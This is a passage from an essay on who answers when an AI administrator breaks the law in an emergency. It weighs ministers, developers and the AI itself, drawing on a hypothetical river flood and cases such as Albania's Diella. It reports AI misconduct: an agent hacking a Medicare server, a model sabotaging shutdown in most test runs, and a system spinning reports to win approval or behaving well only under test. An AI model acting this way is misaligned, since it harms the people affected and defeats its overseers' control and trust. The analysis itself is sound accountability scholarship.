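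The difficulty is that people take on the risk when they deploy the AI, before any particular unlawful act is in view. Gross's official faces one decision and knows what is at stake. A minister who puts an AI in charge of a river accepts a small chance that it will act unlawfully in a future storm, and may have left office by then. A developer can buy insurance, raise its price, or ask the government for an indemnity. If the damages officials owe are already paid for them almost automatically, a company with good lawyers could probably arrange the same.

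Judging the act afterwards may also give the minister a lopsided incentive. If the minister must answer for a flood the system causes unlawfully, but can blame the statute when a city floods because the system obeyed it, the safest policy is to forbid the system ever to break the law. That may be the right policy, but it is strict legality and gives up the flexibility that Gross's model is supposed to provide. To avoid this, the minister would have to answer for failures to act as well.

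A minister exposed to both risks would want to write down exactly when the system may break the law. But anyone who can specify those conditions can also ask the legislature to enact them, so the better they are specified, the weaker the excuse for not having authorised the act beforehand.

### Acting only on predicted approval

The other repair changes how the AI decides. The AI may break the law only if it finds no lawful way to prevent the harm and predicts that an informed ratifying body would very probably approve. In the flood case, it would open the gates only if it put the chance of approval above, say, 95 percent.

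Jefferson reasoned similarly about Louisiana. He wanted Congress to ratify the purchase because it did for the people what they "would have done for themselves had they been in a situation to act." The rule would let an AI act in a crisis without relying on its own view of what matters most. It also gives the AI a reason to hold back when breaking the law would be useful but widely hated.

If everyone accepts the system's forecast of public approval in place of a verdict, the result is Locke's theory again, in which the people consent without anyone asking them. A real body still has to meet and must be free to refuse approval.

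It is also unclear which body the system should predict. If it predicts the actual legislature, others can check its forecasts against real votes, but it will learn the legislature's biases. The city has far more voters than the valley, so a system that forecasts votes accurately may conclude that it can flood 400 homes whenever city voters feel nervous. If it instead predicts an ideal body that is fair to everyone, it will be using its own moral judgement, and nobody can check the forecast because no such body will ever vote.

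A compromise would be to have the system predict the verdict of a real panel that includes people from the valley, and to test it on past emergencies that similar panels have judged. Those tests would provide little evidence about cases where a system obeyed the law when it should have broken it, because ratifying bodies rule on breaches that happened.

The most serious danger is that the AI can influence the body whose approval it predicts. It can make its forecast come true by choosing acts that deserve approval, or by making approval more likely whatever it does. After the flood, the legislature will want to know how close the levee came to failing, and the best answer may come from the system that opened the gates. Its report could be accurate in every sentence but open with the saved city and stay vague about the failed calls to ministers. This could happen even if no one designed the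 system to deceive, because if the developer rewards it for each act that wins approval, training will favour whatever wins approval, including persuasive reports.

Changing what the system predicts can remove some of this influence. It should forecast the verdict of a body that receives only raw records from the system and gets its account of the storm from independent engineers. The developer should also not train the system on the verdicts, although its forecasts will then improve more slowly.

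These precautions do not cover what the system does before the breach. Suppose it could have lowered the river lawfully early in the evening, at some cost to the power company, or started calling ministers two hours sooner. If it did neither, then by midnight, flooding the valley may have been the only way left to save the city, and an honest, well-informed panel might approve. A panel that judged only the opening of the gates would miss the earlier failure, so the prediction has to cover the system's conduct from the first storm warning onwards.

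## Is it the minister or the developer whose conduct is judged?

A panel that reviews events from the first storm warning onward will find that people made few decisions that night. The important human decisions came months or years earlier, when a company trained the model and a minister put it in charge of a river. Parliaments and courts have long experience of judging ministers but very little of judging AI developers, so it is easier to start with the minister.

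### What a minister answers for

In parliamentary systems, a minister answers to parliament for what a department does, including things the minister never heard about. The usual British reference point is the Crichel Down affair of 1954, in which the minister of agriculture, Thomas Dugdale, resigned after civil servants mishandled farmland that the state had taken for bombing practice before the war. In the parliamentary debate in which Dugdale resigned, the home secretary, David Maxwell Fyfe, explained how a minister's duty depends on the case. A minister must defend officials who followed orders or policy, and must accept responsibility for officials' minor mistakes and correct them. If an official did something reprehensible behind the minister's back, the minister does not have to defend the official but must still tell parliament what went wrong.

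A system that floods a valley without approval seems to belong in the last group, so the minister would owe parliament an explanation but perhaps not a resignation. The comparison with civil servants slightly understates the minister's responsibility, because ministers rarely choose their civil servants, whereas somebody under this minister's authority chose the AI, possibly after reading its test results.

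English courts have a related rule, which comes from a wartime seizure somewhat like that of the pumps. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a company challenged the requisition of its food factory because a civil servant, rather than the minister, had made the decision. The Court of Appeal upheld the requisition. Lord Greene explained that ministers have far too many powers to use them all personally, so in constitutional terms the official's decision is the minister's own. He added that a minister who gave an important matter to someone too junior would have to answer for that choice in Parliament.

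Lord Greene's last remark suits an AI administrator well, but the rest of the Carltona principle does not cover the flood. It lets officials in the minister's own department use the minister's powers, and a river authority is usually a separate body. Some statutes also require the minister to decide in person. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed the Irish republican Gerry Adams's 1970s convictions for trying to escape from internment, because a junior minister had signed the detention order and the secretary of state had not considered it personally. A statute that requires a minister's signed order before anyone floods 400 homes looks like the same kind of rule. The authority's lawyers could not argue that the decision was legally the minister's, whether an AI or a human engineer had made it.

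A second difficulty is that there may have been no decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a letter in which the tax office agreed to accept about A$839,000, interest included. He paid, and the tax office then asked for more interest. It said that a staff member had entered details into a computer template, which produced the letter, and that nobody had decided to waive the interest. Two of the three Federal Court judges held that there was no decision, because a decision normally requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion as well as an outward expression of it, and here there was only the expression. Justice Kerr dissented, saying that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to automation and that an agency should not be able to disown something it had presented to the public as a decision.

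Kerr's worry is much stronger for a system that no official operates. On the majority's reasoning, a river authority could tell a court that nobody decided to flood the valley. The residents could still sue for the damage, because that claim doesn't depend on anyone's mental process, but they might have no decision to challenge. Parliaments can close this gap by statute. Australia's social security law treats a computer program's decision as the department head's own if the program runs under arrangements the head made. Such a provision identifies who is answerable, but it presumably covers programs doing the job the law gave them and might not cover a program that does what the law forbids.

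### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's Constitutional Court has come closer to the question of who answers for an AI in government, although it declined to decide the case before it. Diella, the AI system with a minister's title, began in January 2025 as an assistant on the government's online services platform. By September it had handled 972,000 interactions, and the platform had issued 36,000 documents with its digital seal, according to the government's description in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. That month the president appointed the prime minister and the cabinet in two separate decrees, which made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running a virtual minister for AI.

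Thirty-nine opposition MPs asked the court to strike out those provisions. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister duties that appear in neither the constitution nor any statute. A majority of the judges rejected the request on 8 October 2026, and the court published its reasons on 9 November. Radio Nacional (2026) describes three possible routes to a ruling, all of which the majority found closed:

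- The court can check general rules against the constitution. These provisions concerned one particular prime minister, so they contained no general rule.
- It can settle disputes between institutions over their powers. A fifth of the MPs may bring such a dispute only if someone has infringed a power of their own, and these MPs had not identified one.
- It can examine whether an office-holder is eligible for the post. The decrees had not made Diella a member of the cabinet, so there was no office-holder to examine.

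Diella's appointment therefore stays in force, as Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale “Diella”* (2026) notes. But, as ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* stresses, the judges did not find it constitutional.

The majority nevertheless said that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a legal power. It said the body or official that holds the legal power is always responsible for anything a public body does through AI, according to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026). It also said public bodies need a clear legal basis for using AI, human oversight, and a way to suspend the system if someone may have tampered with its data.

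These statements matter less than they would in a ruling on the merits, because the court did not need them to dismiss the case. One judge who agreed with the result wrote separately that the majority should have stopped after finding that the decrees contained no general rule, since the MPs had asked about nothing else.

Judges Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi dissented. They would have heard the case and struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). They thought a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They also rejected the idea that Diella's title was just a political choice or a matter of image, because they thought the title conflicted with the laws on how the government is organised.

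The two sides largely agree on blame, since both want a human office to answer for mistakes. The dissenters' point about the title still seems right. If a government tells the public that a program is a minister, the prime minister can more easily describe a mistake as Diella's. A human minister also has something to lose. NOA's *Cilët janë gjyqtarët që votuan kundër kërkesës së Ramës për Ballukun?* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the same court split four to four on the prime minister's request to lift a criminal-procedure measure suspending Belinda Balluku, the deputy prime minister, from her duties, so the request failed. It also reports that the court affirmed that ministers can be legally responsible for breaking the law.

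The court's formula gives a clear answer for the gates in the flood case. The statute gave the minister the power to flood the valley, so the minister answers for the flood. The formula works less well for the pumps. Perhaps no official had the power to take private pumps that night, in which case nobody would be responsible under the formula. The judges were discussing AI that helps officials use powers they already have. For an act outside everyone's powers, the natural extension is to hold the office that put the system to work responsible.

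### A cabinet that resigned

The Dutch childcare benefits affair shows how far political responsibility can go. For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay childcare support, often tens of thousands of euros, sometimes because of a small paperwork error. The authority used a self-learning risk model to help choose which applications staff would examine, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). It criticised ministers, officials, the parliament that had passed such a harsh law, and the administrative judges who had upheld it. Mark Rutte's whole cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021.

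The ministers resigned over thousands of decisions that none of them had personally made, so a government can fall over a failure of administration. But the penalty was milder than it sounds. An election was already due two months later, the cabinet stayed on as caretaker, and Rutte eventually returned as prime minister with the same four parties. Because the ministers resigned together, parliament also did not first have to determine which of them had done what.

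Human officials made the decisions in the Dutch affair, and nobody defended them as emergency measures. The committee's findings are still a useful model for the flood, because an inquiry into only the minister and the developer would miss the legislature, which required a signature but provided no deputy to sign. The committee, rather than the resignation that followed, established what had happened, much as Australia used a royal commission to investigate Robodebt, its scandal over automated welfare debts.

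### The OpenAI Medicare incident

The Medicare incident of June 2026 is the best evidence so far of how a government treats a developer whose AI breaks into something. The evidence is limited because the agent was not a public administrator and OpenAI did not plead necessity. OpenAI also both developed and used the model, so Australia did not have to divide blame between a company and one of its own ministers.

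OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, and OpenAI expected it to rely on published statistics, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, puts the intrusion at around four to five in the morning, Australian time, on 19 June. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and found that it could make the server run commands through the public reporting page without a password. It read internal program files and settings and left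 a small test file on the server.

Australian officials said the service holds aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that handle individual claims (Anews, *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites*, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records.

OpenAI did not notice the Medicare intrusion for almost two months. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, it began searching its old training and evaluation runs. By October the search was costing more than US$500,000 a day. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, but the company told no one in Australia until 29 days later, on 10 September, when it wrote to an email address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found the message about 36 hours later, and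 the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

The email reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's public statement later that month listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime. Even so, a body that had approved or excused the intrusion based on the email would have been wrong about a material fact, which can invalidate a ratification.

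Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the intrusion on 24 September. Four days later OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee on AI. Parliament had appointed the committee in August, before OpenAI told the government anything, to study AI in general and whether existing law was adequate, as Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) explains.

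Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had delayed to understand more of the facts, but that it now thought it better to warn people with partial information. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach by itself. Information Age reports that he also suggested Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. This was reasonable advice, because the server did have a serious flaw, but such a flaw does not make it acceptable to run commands on someone's server.

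OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify the victims, according to *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, a Reuters report in The Standard. US law does not require disclosure either. The EU's AI Act does, according to Fortune (2026), and gives developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the most severe ones. If a 15-day limit had applied to the Medicare intrusion, counted from 12 August, OpenAI would have missed it by two weeks.

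### Did OpenAI break Australian law?

No Australian authority has publicly found a breach of the law. The Australian Federal Police told parliament that they had received no formal report of a crime, had not begun an investigation, and saw no need for further action at that stage. Information Age reports that on 10 November reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, and that he did not answer directly. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, but this is the article's own wording, not an official finding. If the police never investigated, their inaction is weak evidence of whether the law was broken.

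The likely obstacle to prosecution is state of mind. Australia's basic federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. OpenAI says nobody there knew about the intrusion until August. The agent may have had something like knowledge that its access was unauthorised at the time, but prosecutors cannot charge it.

Also on 10 November, the government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review by its own agencies and accepted all of them. It did not publish the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The government plans to create an AI safety regulator, require companies to report incidents, and introduce legislation in 2027. It will also consider a new "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if it was responsible for developing a model that engaged in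 harmful conduct and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded." Australia already has a "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose staff or agents bribe foreign officials.

The new offence would avoid the state-of-mind problem by judging the company's precautions. That seems sensible for the Medicare intrusion, which had no benefit to weigh against the harm. But it could be unfair to the developer in the flood case. Flooding 400 homes is harmful conduct even if it saves a city, and a court might ask only whether the company had taken reasonable steps to stop its system from doing it. The offence would need a defence for harm that prevented a much greater harm, or prosecutors would have to wait for a ratifying body's verdict on the flood.

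As the government describes it, the offence also applies only to companies that develop models. A minister who carelessly deployed a system would still answer only to parliament. The government is separately planning a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies, so Australia may judge developers and ministers under different laws for the same event.

According to HeadTopics, companies that report incidents promptly can expect some protection from penalties. This resembles Gross's bargain, in which an official confesses and hopes for forgiveness, except that the company would know the terms in advance. HeadTopics does not expect OpenAI to face consequences for the Medicare intrusion itself. Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct implications as minor. OpenAI has faced a public scolding and a hearing at which it could reply, but no formal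 finding.

### Four tests for dividing the blame

When the developer and the minister are different parties, somebody has to work out what each did wrong. The four obvious tests lead to different conclusions in the flood case.

| Test | Against the minister | Against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Control:** who could shape what the system did? | Set its goals and connected it to the gates | Trained it to weigh the law against other harms |
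| **Foreseeability:** who could see a breach coming? | Knew the river, the statute and the gaps in the on-call rota | Knew how the model behaved in testing |
| **Benefit:** who gained from taking the risk? | Saved on staff and may get credit for the city | Earned fees and a reputation |
| **Power to stop:** who could have intervened? | Could have kept an official on duty with a switch | Could have withdrawn the model |

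Supporters of stricter rules for developers usually base their case on control. Greg Sadler, lead author of an Australian report that drew on 64 experts, argues in EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) that regulation should assign each risk to whoever can best manage it. He compares making businesses answer for flaws inside a developer's model to making drivers install their own airbags. The comparison is persuasive for flaws that only the developer can find or fix. But a department that cannot see inside a model can still decide what to connect it to, and this one could have fitted the gates with a lock that opens only with the minister's key. The minister therefore had more control than the developer over whether the system could flood anything, even though the developer had more control over its inclination to break the law.

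Foreseeability depends on what each party knew and what it should have found out. Neither could have predicted this particular storm, but they only needed to know that the system would sometimes meet a legal limit and go past it. The developer is better placed to know this about the model, while the minister is better placed to know that nobody answers the telephone at midnight. The greatest danger may come from these two facts together, which neither party will see unless they talk to each other.

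Who benefited is a poor test of who is to blame, since the city's residents gained most from the flood and did nothing wrong. It is a better guide to who should pay. If the city kept its homes because the valley lost 400, it seems fair for taxpayers, including those in the city, to fund the rebuilding even if nobody is at fault.

The power to stop a system is of little use to someone who doesn't know what it is doing. OpenAI could have shut down its agent at any point during the Medicare intrusion, but it didn't learn of the intrusion for almost two months. In the flood case, the system might open the gates within a few minutes of its last failed call, and the developer may, for good security reasons, have no live connection to a government network. A better version of the test is who could have arranged to be able to stop the system. That is mostly the minister, and the Albanian court similarly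 expects public bodies to be able to suspend the AI they use.

If one test has to come first for an AI administrator, the best is probably who controlled its deployment, because the minister can prevent the unlawful act without understanding the model. That makes the minister the first person to question, but whether the minister is the most to blame depends on what the developer knew and disclosed.

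The phrase "dividing blame" is also slightly misleading. Compensation has to add up to the cost of the damage, so the state pays less if the developer pays more, but a minister who ignored a warning is no less careless because the developer was careless too. A ratifying body should therefore make a separate finding about each party. The residents should be able to claim their whole loss from the authority or the state while it argues with the developer about who reimburses whom. Otherwise 400 families would have to wait for a technical dispute about training methods to be settled.

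### A minister who bought a system known to break rules

Suppose the developer had told the minister that the system exceeded its legal powers in 2 of every 1,000 simulated storms. That sounds like a small risk. But if the river has 30 storms a year and the contract runs for ten years, the system will face 300 storms, and the chance of at least one breach is

1 − 0.998³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45,

or 45 percent, assuming that the simulations were realistic and the storms are independent of one another. A minister who signed that contract accepted nearly even odds of an unlawful act and could not later call it unforeseeable. Lord Greene's remark about giving important work to someone unfit for it applies almost exactly.

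The developer's disclosure counts in its favour, though it may not be enough. A figure buried in a technical annex does little to inform a minister, and a company that knows its product breaks the law could decline to sell it to a river authority until it has fixed the problem. If the developer had hidden the figure, it would deserve most of the condemnation. The minister would still have to explain to parliament why the department had not run its own tests, or why it had accepted a later version of the model without repeating them.

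The minister might also have reduced the risk after buying the system. If the department kept a deputy on call and required two separate alarms before the gates could move, and both failed, the minister took the warning seriously and deserves much less blame for the same flood.

The worst case is a minister who bought the system because it would break the flood statute. Changing the statute would have meant arguing publicly with the valley's residents, and the purchase let the minister avoid that. The flood is then very close to the minister's own extra-legal act, ordered months in advance and without the open admission that Gross's model requires. A ratifying body could only discover this from the procurement records, so it needs the power to demand them.

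A good outcome should not protect either party from these findings. The contract covered every storm for ten years, including storms in which the levee would have held. A legislature that ratified this one flood could therefore still censure the minister for signing the contract.

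## Can the AI itself be condemned?

Suppose an inquiry finds little fault with the people responsible for the river. The developer disclosed its test results and the minister took sensible precautions, but the on-call deputy's phone battery died and both alarms failed. The gates still opened, and many of the 400 families in the valley will say that the AI did it and should answer for it.

### When no person deserves the blame

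Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that people can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. A machine that keeps learning may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen, and then no person meets the usual conditions for blame.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He thinks that if such a weapon commits a war crime, it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, and pointless to blame the machine, because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. He concludes that armies should not use these weapons. In *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016), John Danaher argues that people usually want to see the wrongdoer punished after a serious wrong. When a robot has caused the harm, there is no suitable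 target for punishment, and Danaher worries that people will choose an unsuitable one.

Matthias's gap is probably narrower than it appears for an AI administrator, because a minister who has seen the developer's test results knows that a breach may well come, even if she cannot say which storm will bring it. Danaher's gap is harder to close, because a finding that someone should have charged the deputy's phone will not satisfy people who have lost their homes.

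It is unclear whether punishing the AI would satisfy them either. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reviews research from psychology, law, philosophy and human-robot interaction and finds that the desire to punish AI is poorly understood. It warns of a "satisfaction gap" if the law's treatment of AI, with or without punishment, falls short of what the public expects.

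### Four conditions of blame

People usually condemn someone only if that person can understand the charge, could have acted otherwise, is still the same person, and can be sanctioned or reformed. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics service in June 2026 is a useful real test case.

The AI administrator could probably explain the charge if someone showed it the records. According to O'Keefe and colleagues in *Law-Following AI*, leading AI systems could already reason about laws written in ordinary language "with some reliability" in 2025. But a person who understands a charge normally also sees it as a reason not to have committed the act. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* uses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between accepting the law as a standard for one's own conduct and only wanting to avoid its sanctions, and suggests that AI systems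 might be designed to accept the law in this way. An inquiry could not tell from an AI's apology which attitude it had, because developers train models to produce suitable replies.

The agent's ability to act otherwise is easier to test than a person's, because the developer can run the model again. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites a shutdown experiment by Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs, but not in the other 21. That variation proves little by itself, because it could be random. Blame depends on whether the behaviour changes in response to good reasons. Testers could repeat the Medicare task with a clear warning that the files were private. If the agent then stopped, that would show it can at least respond to the reason that should have stopped it in June.

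The third condition is harder to meet. The run that broke into the server ended long before OpenAI discovered it in August. The trained model may still exist, but OpenAI could have altered or copied it since, and a new run would normally start with no memory of the old one.

The fourth condition has two parts, reform and sanctions. OpenAI can reform the model by retraining it, and can then test whether the retraining worked. On sanctions, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that bureaucracies need officials who reliably respond to penalties. Human officials do, because they cannot choose to stop caring about their liberty, income or rank. Engineers can build an AI that responds to penalties, but an operator or a hacker can later remove the response. Schmitz and Bryson therefore see deleting a misbehaving AI as a security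 measure, and say it no more holds the AI accountable than swatting a fly holds the fly responsible.

### Punishing something that may feel nothing

If blame requires all four conditions, the Medicare agent cannot be blamed. A government might still want to punish an AI to show others that it disapproves of what the AI did. In *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965), Joel Feinberg argued that punishment expresses public disapproval, unlike penalties such as parking fines and disqualifications. One of his examples is a pilot who fires on another country's aircraft. The pilot's government disavows the attack if it punishes him and seems to accept it if it does nothing. A government whose AI has flooded a valley similarly needs to show whether it accepts what the AI did.

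*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) is the fullest treatment of whether criminal law could condemn an AI. It focuses on "Hard AI Crimes", where a machine has in effect committed a crime and no identifiable person is criminally at fault. Punishing the AI in such cases could deter developers, owners and users, who would lose a valuable system. It could also support public confidence in the law if people see the AI as blameworthy, even if they are mistaken.

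The obvious objection is that an AI has no guilty mind, and Abbott and Sarch consider three ways around it:

- Courts could attribute a person's state of mind to the AI, as they attribute an employee's to a company. This fails in the hard cases, where no person has a guilty mind to borrow.
- Legislatures could create offences that require no guilty mind. For people this is often unjust, because it brands the innocent as wrongdoers, but Abbott and Sarch think an AI has no feelings or interests that would make it unfair. Criminal law would still normally require a voluntary act. A statute could avoid that problem by giving AIs a duty to prevent certain harms and punishing the failure to do so.
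- Courts could develop tests for intent or knowledge in an AI, perhaps with experts to explain how it works. Abbott and Sarch call this the most speculative answer.

The second route is the most practical, but it weakens the reason for punishing at all. If punishment is meant to express disapproval of a culpable choice, a conviction that requires no culpability expresses much less. Abbott and Sarch also worry that punishing AIs would suggest that AIs are on a par with people and encourage claims that they have rights. They conclude that there is a coherent case for punishing AIs but that doing so isn't worth the disruption. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law for people, perhaps with wider civil liability.

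That conclusion seems right for the flood. Feinberg's reason for punishing the pilot was to express disapproval, and a legislature can disavow the flooding by resolution without putting software on trial. An early case that Abbott and Sarch describe had a similar outcome. In 2015 Swiss police seized Random Darknet Shopper, a program that artists had given $100 in bitcoin a week to spend online, after it bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport for an exhibition. The authorities eventually returned the program and everything except the drugs. The prosecutor accepted that possessing Ecstasy was a reasonable way to start a public debate, so the excuse rested on a public good that the artists intended.

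### Legal duties without moral agency

Law-Following AI, by O'Keefe and colleagues, avoids the question of whether an AI deserves punishment. They want the law to treat capable AI agents as "legal actors", a term they invented. A legal actor has legal duties and can take actions that the law counts as its own, but it need not have rights. The law already does the reverse for infants, who have rights but few duties. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that slavery is the main historical example of duties without rights, and say that it is no model for their proposal.

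They argue that AI systems should have duties because they can reason about them. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to do so. Where a duty depends on intent, they suggest that courts could look for a plan, or a disposition to bring about some result, without deciding whether the AI has experiences. They argue that without such duties, a government could replace a human official, who must obey the law, with an AI that has no obligations of its own.

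This would give a ratifying body a standard it otherwise lacks, one that applies directly to the system. The body could find that the AI breached its duty not to flood the valley without a signed order, and the finding would not imply that the AI was wicked. Such a duty would also be compatible with the Albanian court's view that Diella holds no legal power of its own, because a duty is not a power. The idea is far from settled. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, but O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim that the participants reached a consensus.

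A duty also needs a means of enforcement. Hernandez Delgado points out that courts already deal with defendants that are not legal persons. English courts can hear a claim against a ship, and Spanish law lets people sue certain investment funds. She suggests that an AI could have a similar fund, kept separate from its developer's money, to pay fines and damages.

Fining an AI could work well if the AI belongs to a private company. For a river authority's AI, a fine would usually move public money from one government account to another. A dedicated fund could still help the valley's residents if it paid them quickly, but it would then be an insurance scheme, which a government could set up without giving the AI any duties.

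### Which AI would it be?

Before a ratifying body can condemn an AI, it has to identify which AI it is condemning. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a hypothetical crime set in 2030. A user lets an AI agent improve a slow home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which work with other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the AIs involved no longer exist, and nobody can identify the one that approved the connection.

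Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which connects each action to a human who may have to answer for it, from "thick" identification, which sorts AIs into lasting agents with coherent goals so that a sanction affects the agent that acted. They explain thick identification with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame and Betty doesn't care about her, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If both are content as long as either gets her way, Anna will willingly confess to everything Betty does. Whether to treat them as one agent or two therefore depends on what they want.

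It is very hard to establish which AI is responsible for an act and what its goals were. Copies can work as a swarm or combine with other companies' models, and some exist only for a few minutes. An agent can also survive while its developer replaces its model, instructions and memory piece by piece. Researchers mostly have to infer an AI's goals from its behaviour, and two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

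Now suppose that thirty river authorities use the same model, and that the system in the flood case consisted of twelve running copies, or instances. One produced the forecast, one tried to call the minister, one opened the gates, and the others did routine work. There are at least three candidates for condemnation:

- **The instance** that opened the gates is the closest thing to a culprit, but it may have stopped running when the storm ended. It may also have acted reasonably on a bad forecast from another instance.
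- **The model** still exists, but condemning it would affect twenty-nine authorities whose valleys stayed dry.
- **The deployment** is the model together with this authority's instructions, memory, data and control of the gates. It lasts longer than an instance and affects nobody else, but it includes choices that people at the authority made.

Engineers could help choose between the last two by running the model through the same simulated storm in all thirty authorities' set-ups, then running different models in this authority's set-up. If the model opens the gates unlawfully almost everywhere, the finding should be about the model, and the other twenty-nine authorities need to be told. If almost any model does so under this authority's instructions, the finding should be about the deployment. If the fault appears only when this model is given these instructions, both need attention.

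Arbel and colleagues draw the line differently. They look for shared goals because they want sanctions to deter AIs. A ratifying body mainly needs to prevent another breach, so it should look for what caused the first one.

Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that people own but AIs run. It could own property and be sued, and each of its actions would need a digital certificate. Because AIs need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, the AIs in charge would have a reason to obey the law and keep out other AIs that might get the company fined. Arbel and colleagues say this requires only that AIs behave as if they pursue goals, whether or not they feel anything.

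If it worked, an A-corp would restore some of the deterrence that an AI administrator lacks. The certificates would also be useful in a river authority, since every command to the gates could be traced to the deployment that issued it. The financial incentive is riskier in government. A system that stands to lose its resources after an unlawful act has a reason to hide it, but the case for letting an AI break the law in an emergency depends on immediate disclosure.

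### What a finding against the AI could change

The quickest response to an unlawful flood is to take away the system's control of the gates. It could keep forecasting river levels while a human engineer decided how to respond. Removing control is closer to what Feinberg calls disqualification than to punishment, so it does not require a verdict on blame. A minister could do it on the night of the flood, before any inquiry began. Hernandez Delgado describes stronger versions, in which regulators revoke an AI's licence to use computing power, put it under outside administration, or require new safety tests before anyone can deploy it again.

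Retraining is the nearest equivalent to rehabilitation. The developer should aim it at the particular fault, such as giving up too soon on reaching the minister by phone, and then test the system on storms left out of the training. It should not simply reward the system for acts that the ratifying body approved, for the reasons discussed earlier. Retraining might also teach the system to behave well only when it recognises a test, so it is a poor reason to return control of the gates at once.

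Retiring the model is the most drastic option, though it need not mean deleting it. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that training produces) of its retired models. Arbel and colleagues note that one reason was the risk that models would act to avoid shutdown. They question whether preserving the weights will reassure a model whose goals belong to a particular conversation or task. A ratifying body has a simpler reason to keep them, since engineers may need to run the model again if someone challenges the finding. If the model is retired, the thirty river authorities will need a replacement before the next storm, and an older system might forecast so badly that more people drown.

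None of these measures does much for the people in the valley. A ratifying body can give them a published finding in which it explains what happened, states whether flooding their homes was wrong, and identifies the rule that should have protected them. In this way it can express public disapproval without pretending that the AI feels ashamed. It should address the finding to the residents, since they are the ones who will read it and care about it.

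### Does blaming the AI protect people?

Governments and companies have an obvious motive to blame software. Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears because people wrongly treat something as a moral agent. They argue that ethics sinks result from decisions about how to design a system and the office around it, that AI does not make them inevitable, and that an office that allows one is evidently negligent. On that argument, a minister who says that nobody could have controlled the AI has admitted to being at fault for putting it in charge.

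The opposite injustice can also happen. Schmitz and Bryson cite Madeleine Elish's warning about "moral crumple zones", in which a human overseer takes the blame for a system that nobody could really control. It would be easy to blame the flood on a night-shift engineer who had a screen full of alerts and no working override. A finding that the system acted outside anyone's practical control could protect that engineer, but it would leave open the question of who designed the job that way.

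Defenders of duties for AI reply that the system's fault need not reduce anyone else's, just as the developer's need not reduce the minister's. O'Keefe and colleagues say that giving an AI duties does not excuse its developers and users, who should also have a duty to ensure that it follows the law. Arbel and colleagues draw an analogy to a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. The law can hold the employee liable, and Walmart too if a manager ordered the killing or could easily have prevented it.

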